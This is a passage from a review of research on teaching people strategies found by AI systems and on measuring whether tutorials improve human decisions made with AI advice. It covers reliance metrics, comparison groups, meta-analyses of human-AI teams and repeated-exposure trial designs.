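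*ReShap* (2026) tested whether people could predict a machine's moves, which is less demanding than testing whether they score higher themselves. The study gave 50 people situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, along with a decision tree drawn from a learned policy, and asked which move the tree would make. The researchers measured accuracy, speed and trust, but not whether people played better afterwards.

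### Step-by-step instructions

A flowchart of this kind can be tedious because players have to think of each spot themselves and go through the flowchart again to decide whether to look there. *Boosting human decision-making with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that turns AI-Interpret's formula into instructions to carry out in order.

The method splits the formula wherever it contains an "or" and goes through the recorded games to see in which order the parts came into play. For each change from one part to the next, it searches for a condition that was false before the change and true after it. This becomes an "until". It then deletes any condition that makes the recorded games less probable under the instructions. For the version where the last step matters most, the result has a single line:

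$$\big(\text{unseen} \wedge \text{furthest}\big)\ \textbf{until}\ \big(\text{all furthest seen} \vee \text{best value found}\big)$$

A dictionary supplies the words for a particular task. For a road trip, "furthest" becomes the most distant hotels and "value" becomes their prices.

Before writing the algorithm, the researchers tested whether people followed a strategy better from written sentences than from a flowchart. They asked 42 people to follow the most complicated of the three strategies, half from a flowchart and half from two handwritten sentences. Coloured marks replaced the technical conditions, and people did not know that the numbers on the screen were rewards, so they had no reason to use a strategy of their own. People given the sentences matched the strategy in 85.2 percent of their looks and took 21 seconds per round, compared with 68.8 percent and 32 seconds for those given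 the flowchart. The groups were small, and the scores their looks would have earned did not differ significantly.

The second experiment tested instructions from the algorithm on 109 people, who were free to ignore them. In one task, people planned a road trip that ended in a city with an airport. Hotels on the way cost $30 to $45 a night. Most of those in airport cities cost $260 to $380, but one cost $20. Each price check cost $10. In the other task, people chose among three mortgages after checking at most three of the nine interest rates. The rates for the last 25 years mattered most.

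| | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cheapest mortgage | 46.8% | 80.7% |
| Points in the road-trip task | 237 | 276 |

Both differences were significant. In both tasks, the advice was essentially to check the most distant consequences first and stop on finding the best possible value. People can usually tell which loan is cheapest from the three long-term mortgage rates, so they only had to understand and trust one sentence of advice.

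The researchers designed both tasks so that long-term consequences mattered most. The same advice would mislead a borrower who plans to sell the house after three years, because the cost would then depend on the early rates. The method can produce new instructions for a new problem, but someone has to describe the problem correctly first, which would be much harder for a real mortgage.

Like the kitchen tips, the instructions stayed on the screen. Becker and colleagues write that they cannot tell from their experiments whether people understood why the strategy works or simply followed the advice. They did not test whether people made better decisions later, without the instructions.

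### Passing a strategy from person to person

People who learn a machine's strategy could teach it to others who have never seen the machine. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,155 people in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. People learned the strategy by watching someone else play, not from a tip or a flowchart.

Each player made ten moves through a network of 12 points and collected the reward on each link. Most people avoid losses and take the largest reward they can see, which earns at most $10 \times 200 = 2{,}000$ points. A better strategy accepts three losses of 50 points to reach a part of the network where each link pays 400:

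$$3 \times (-50) + 7 \times 400 = 2{,}650$$

A small neural network found this strategy after about five minutes of training.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were machines. Each player in later generations saw the average scores of five randomly drawn members of the previous generation and picked one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine. They watched that player solve four networks, copied each solution and then tried the same network alone. Afterwards they solved four new networks, and the next generation could watch those solutions.

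In the populations without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. The strategy spread to people in all 15 populations that started with machines, and nine of those populations still had it in the last generation, long after the machines were gone.

A difficult strategy can survive partly because newcomers choose whom to copy. Suppose three of the eight players in a generation have mastered it. A newcomer who sees five of the eight has a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one of the three, and can recognise them by their scores. If only one player has mastered it, the chance is 62.5 percent. The strategy can therefore last even if most people fail to learn it. In a computer simulation of the experiment, the machines' contribution disappeared when newcomers copied someone at random.

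Players in the first generation after the machines scored about 405 points more than their counterparts in the all-human populations, but this advantage shrank to 229 points by the last generation. In each generation, 30 to 50 percent of people in the populations with machines wrote that they accepted losses on purpose. They could describe the strategy, which suggests they were not just repeating moves. Every network was also new to them, so they could not have succeeded by memorising a path.

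Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy spreads only if it is hard for people to discover, easy enough for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. In pilot versions of the game, people found the simpler strategies without help, and failed to learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The third condition may be the hardest to meet in a workplace. Players could see the average scores of the five players they could learn from, but a hospital can rarely rank its doctors so clearly, and a good decision may take months to show results.

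The experiment tested whether a strategy is preserved as it passes along a chain of people. It did not test how well one person remembers it over time, because each participant took part once, for about 14 minutes, and demonstrated the strategy shortly after learning it.

### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

The players in these experiments were beginners at games that researchers had invented. Finding something new to teach people who have played a game all their lives is harder. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to do this using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

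They looked for concepts in AlphaZero's neural network, where a concept is a piece of knowledge that helps to solve a task. The method represents each one as a list of numbers $v$, a direction in the network's internal calculations, and searches for

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the constraints that define the concept hold}$$

The term $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in the list. Keeping it small sets most of them to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Many of the concepts concern plans that take several moves, so the researchers used both the network and the program's search through possible continuations.

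They then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. A concept counted as new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and as teachable if it helped another AI program that did not know it. That program served much like a simulated student, letting the researchers discard many concepts without taking up a grandmaster's time.

The concepts that passed had no names. The researchers chose chess positions to illustrate each one, without trying to write it down as a rule, and relied on strong players to see what the positions had in common. In one position, most players would continue the attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, combining familiar ideas in a way that goes against the usual advice about when to use them.

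Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to find the best moves in such positions, studied AlphaZero's choices and then tried again. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often the second time, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. This is the most ambitious test of whether people can learn what a machine has discovered, because these players already knew nearly everything other people could teach them.

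The study had only four players, and if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. Schut and colleagues compared the players' results only with their own earlier ones, so practice with this kind of puzzle may account for part of the gain. Agreeing with AlphaZero on selected positions also doesn't show that a player would win more games, because in a game the player has to notice without a prompt that the concept applies. Grandmasters are unusually good at drawing a general idea from a few positions, and a club player who saw the same queen retreat might remember only the move.

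## How to tell whether a tutorial improved decisions

Practice may explain part of the grandmasters' gain, and the same doubt applies to any tutorial that researchers evaluate only by testing people before and after it.

### Comparison groups and tests

The simplest check is to give the same test to a group that had no training. Otherwise, researchers may credit the tutorial when the cases were easy or when people would have improved anyway. All five tutorials in the first hotel-review experiment would have looked effective without this comparison.

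Comparing a tutorial only with no training doesn't reveal which part of the tutorial helped. A worked example combines practice, feedback and content from the model, such as coloured words. Suppose untrained people get 55 percent of reviews right, people who judge ten reviews and see only the true answers get 61 percent, and people who also see the coloured words get 63 percent. The tutorial appears to add eight points, but the coloured words account for only two of them. Including a group with equal practice keeps researchers from crediting the model with what people learned from feedback. Because Ai and colleagues included such a group, they could tell that machine-written lessons added nothing to practice.

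Researchers also have to decide whether to leave help on the screen during the test. If they do, a high score may only mean that people can read words highlighted in red and green, so a test without help is needed to show that they learned a pattern. But reviewers who will work with a model need to be tested with it, because someone can learn to spot fakes and still follow the model's wrong answers. Testing trained and untrained people with and without help takes four groups, and shows whether the tutorial adds anything when help is available.

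A delayed test distinguishes a lasting skill from a lesson that is still fresh in people's minds. The delay should match the job; for a moderator, it might be weeks. Some participants will not come back, and those who do may be the keenest, so researchers should check that the groups lose similar numbers of people. Testing people on new kinds of cases, such as hotels outside Chicago, helps show whether they have understood the lesson or only memorised a cue.

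Before recruiting any of these groups, researchers can check whether decisions could improve much. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on detecting deceptive text and one on judging whether a text was positive or negative. In the second, the explanations contained little useful information that people's own answers lacked, which helps explain why people hardly improved. The paper suggests first testing some people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they are missing. The same pilot would help researchers choose what to put in a tutorial.

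### Switching and holding firm

Accuracy on its own doesn't show how people used a model. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures for experiments in which a person answers, sees the model's answer and then answers again:

$$\text{switching} = \frac{\text{first wrong, model right, final answer right}}{\text{first wrong, model right}}$$

$$\text{holding firm} = \frac{\text{first right, model wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first right, model wrong}}$$

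These measures are called relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Both equal 1 for someone who always knows whether to follow the model or keep their own answer. They leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the model's, because someone who already agreed with the model may not be relying on it.

Suppose two groups, one with a tutorial and one without, judge the same 100 reviews. The model is right on 80 reviews, and each group's first answers are right on 62. People keep any answer that matches the model's.

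| | Reviews | Right in the end, no tutorial | Right in the end, tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and model both right at first | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Person wrong, model right | 30 | 12 | 21 |
| Person right, model wrong | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 71 | 77 |

The tutorial raises accuracy by six points. Switching to the model's correct answer rises from 40 to 70 percent, but holding firm when the model is wrong drops from 75 to 50 percent, so people now abandon a correct answer twice as often. Accuracy still rises because the model is usually right when the two disagree. The tutorial leads to nine more good switches and three more bad ones. If each bad switch missed a tumour and each good one prevented a false alarm, a hospital might reject the tutorial despite the higher accuracy.

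Real experiments have found the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples switched to correct answers more often than people who saw which features mattered, but kept their own answers less often than people who had no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of decisions with appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

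A tutorial can raise accuracy by getting people to follow the model more often, without improving their judgement. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give an example with ten binary decisions and a model that is right on seven. A person who follows the model on seven cases could get anywhere from four to ten decisions right, depending on which seven they choose, and would average 5.8 if they chose at random. Following it on eight random cases raises the average to 6.2, and following it on all ten raises it to 7. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following a model too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. Telling people that a model is accurate may reduce the first loss, but reducing the second requires better judgement of individual cases.

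Studies define over-reliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed used Schemmer and colleagues' definition, while another ten used an older one that counts every wrong answer a person accepts, even if the person was already wrong. In the hotel-review example, over-reliance is 55 percent without the tutorial and 70 percent with it under the older definition, but 25 and 50 percent under Schemmer and colleagues' definition. Readers who compare percentages across studies need to know which definition each study used.

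Asking for a first answer also has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real jobs have no such step, and that people may stick to their first guess once they have written it down. A tutorial that works well in a two-step experiment might work less well for moderators who see the model's prediction immediately.

### Ratings and proxy tasks

Testing real decisions is expensive, so researchers often instead ask people whether they liked the help or give them a proxy task, such as forward simulation. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether either measure predicts how well people decide.

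The study used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. The AI was right 75 percent of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's answer and its explanations.

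| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people who predicted the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people who made the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Forward simulation did not show that one explanation would be better for catching mistakes. The ratings were misleading, because people who made the decisions preferred and trusted the explanation that made them less likely to catch the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

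They suggest that the difference comes from how much effort people make. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but when judging a meal they can skip the explanation and accept the answer. People found the ingredients more demanding to think through, so they may have skipped them more often, while the effort made the AI seem more competent.

A smaller study supports this. Its 11 participants thought aloud while making real decisions, yet most preferred the similar meals, like the people in the prediction task. Talking probably made them examine the explanations more closely. The students who thought aloud during the hotel-review tutorials may also have worked harder at the patterns than the online workers, so their interviews are a better guide to what confuses people than to how people behave on their own.

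In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI followed its advice more often, but their ratings accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. Even if the ratings predicted this perfectly, they would show only how much people follow a model, and someone who always follows it will accept all its mistakes. A high rating is still useful to a designer, since people are unlikely to finish a tutorial they dislike.

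### Beating people and beating the model

In the example with 100 reviews, people who took the tutorial got 77 right. They would have got 62 without the model, and the model alone would have got 80. Whether the tutorial succeeded depends on what would happen without it. If the law requires a person to decide, the fair comparison is with people who haven't taken the tutorial. If the organisation could let the model decide, people have to do better than the model to justify involving them.

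They do so only if they save more cases by holding firm than they lose by failing to switch:

$$12 \times \text{holding firm} > 30 \times (1 - \text{switching})$$

With the tutorial, people keep a correct answer in 6 reviews where the model is wrong, but they also keep a wrong answer in 9 reviews where the model is right, so they finish three reviews behind the model. If they still kept their answer in only half the cases where they should, they would have to switch in more than 80 percent of the cases where they should in order to beat the model.

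Most experiments end up in this position. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$). On a test with a standard deviation of 11 points, these would be a gain of about seven points and a loss of about 2.5.

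People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better of the two ($g = 0.46$), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. On birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. People who know a subject well are probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong.

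Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. A later analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents found 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results from them. As in the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better overall than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone ($g = -0.35$). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI explained its answers.

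The newer explanations may be better, since language models can give reasons in plain sentences. But the same pattern would appear if explanations only persuaded people to follow a strong AI more often. The researchers also call this finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. Small experiments reported larger gains over people working alone, which can mean that disappointing small studies went unpublished. Neither analysis isolates tutorials, and the later one includes a caution that its estimates do not establish effects on learning or skill retention.

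Averages can hide people who outperform the model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of 80 people who saw only an AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was lower among people who saw explanations written to persuade. Some of the 24 may have been lucky, and a second test would show whether the same people outperform the AI again.

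A tutorial should also be compared with other ways of combining people's and models' judgements. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined a procedure that collects the person's and the AI's judgements independently and uses a tiebreaker when they disagree. This procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. For a group of dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice brought no improvement, while the independent procedure raised accuracy by three percentage points. An organisation might therefore gain more by hiding the model's answer until people have decided than by teaching them when to trust it.

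### What happens after the first session

Most of this evidence comes from single sessions. Raees and Papangelis note that studies of reliance usually measure one-off interactions, although people may rely on a system differently after using it for a while. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, only 51 of which dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

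They define four effects that a longer trial could measure. Suppose researchers test four groups of reviewers after eight weeks. The scores are made up:

| Help in earlier weeks | Help today | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 70% |
| Yes | Yes | 75% |
| Yes | No | 56% |

The immediate effect of help is $70 - 60 = 10$ points. The habituation effect, from having used the help before, is $75 - 70 = 5$ points. These add up to the global effect of 15 points. The skilling effect is $56 - 60 = -4$ points, so people who lose the help do worse than people who never had it. Researchers who compared only constant help with no help would find the 15-point gain but miss the loss of skill. If half of each group had also taken a tutorial, they could see whether training prevents that loss.

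Whether these effects are positive or negative suggests when to train people. If help does harm at first and becomes useful later, Wang and Baiocchi recommend realistic practice before people use it on actual decisions. If help is useful at first but less useful later, people may have begun to accept or ignore all of it, and refresher training might help.

Many trials switch help on and off at random from one decision to the next, which can give misleading results if habits build up. Say a model is right on a share $\mu$ of two-way decisions, help appears on a share $p$ of them, and constant exposure would eventually make people $\beta$ more likely to agree with the model. In a long trial, the estimated benefit is then too low by

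$$(1-p)(2\mu - 1)\beta$$

With $\mu = 0.8$, $p = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the estimate is six percentage points too low, because people in the trial get only half the exposure they would get in daily use. If people gradually learn to ignore the model because of its mistakes, the same kind of trial overstates how well the help would work in practice.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have help, some never do, and the rest start or stop at different times. With ten periods, the trial needs 20 schedules and so at least 20 people, and many more for precise estimates. In their simulations of growing agreement with a model, this design estimated the global effect better than the simpler trial only with more than about 175 decision-makers when habits were strong, and more than about 3,700 when habits were weak. Few hospitals could supply that many doctors, but the simpler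 trial cannot easily measure the loss of skill, however many people take part.

Repeated use also complicates the measures of switching and holding firm, which depend on a person's first answer being independent of the model. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose colds, influenza and dengue fever before and after seeing an AI's answer. They noticed that working with the AI could change people's first answers on later cases. Someone who has picked up a model's tendency to diagnose dengue will agree with it from the start, and the measures will leave those cases out. Researchers can detect this by comparing first answers with those of people who have never seen the model.

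### Crowd workers and professionals

In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were crowd workers or other people without special expertise. About half of the studies reported this as a limitation. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI, so some findings come from studies that tested neither the people nor the systems that would do the work in practice.

The 2024 pooled analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, while the 2026 analysis found that crowd workers tended to benefit less from AI than other people did. The second result is exploratory too, and crowd workers may have had different tasks. Professionals have more at stake and more knowledge to help them question a wrong answer. They may also have less to learn, because a pattern that surprises an online worker could be familiar to a moderator with ten years' experience.

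The choice of participants affects what an onboarding tutorial teaches. IntegrAI picks lessons by finding where people make mistakes, so data from crowd workers would produce lessons about crowd workers' mistakes. A pathologist might already be good at those cases and need help with others. Crowd workers are better stand-ins when the job needs no special training, as with spotting traffic lights, or when researchers want a cheap way to rule out confusing versions of a tutorial.

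Professionals are hard to recruit, so experiments with them are often too small. With 20 people per group judging 20 cases each, a tutorial would have to raise accuracy from 60 to about 67 percent for the difference to be statistically significant, even if chance were the only source of variation. If each person judged 200 cases, a gain of about two points could be enough. Differences in skill between the professionals would raise both thresholds, but researchers can reduce this effect by also testing everyone before the training.
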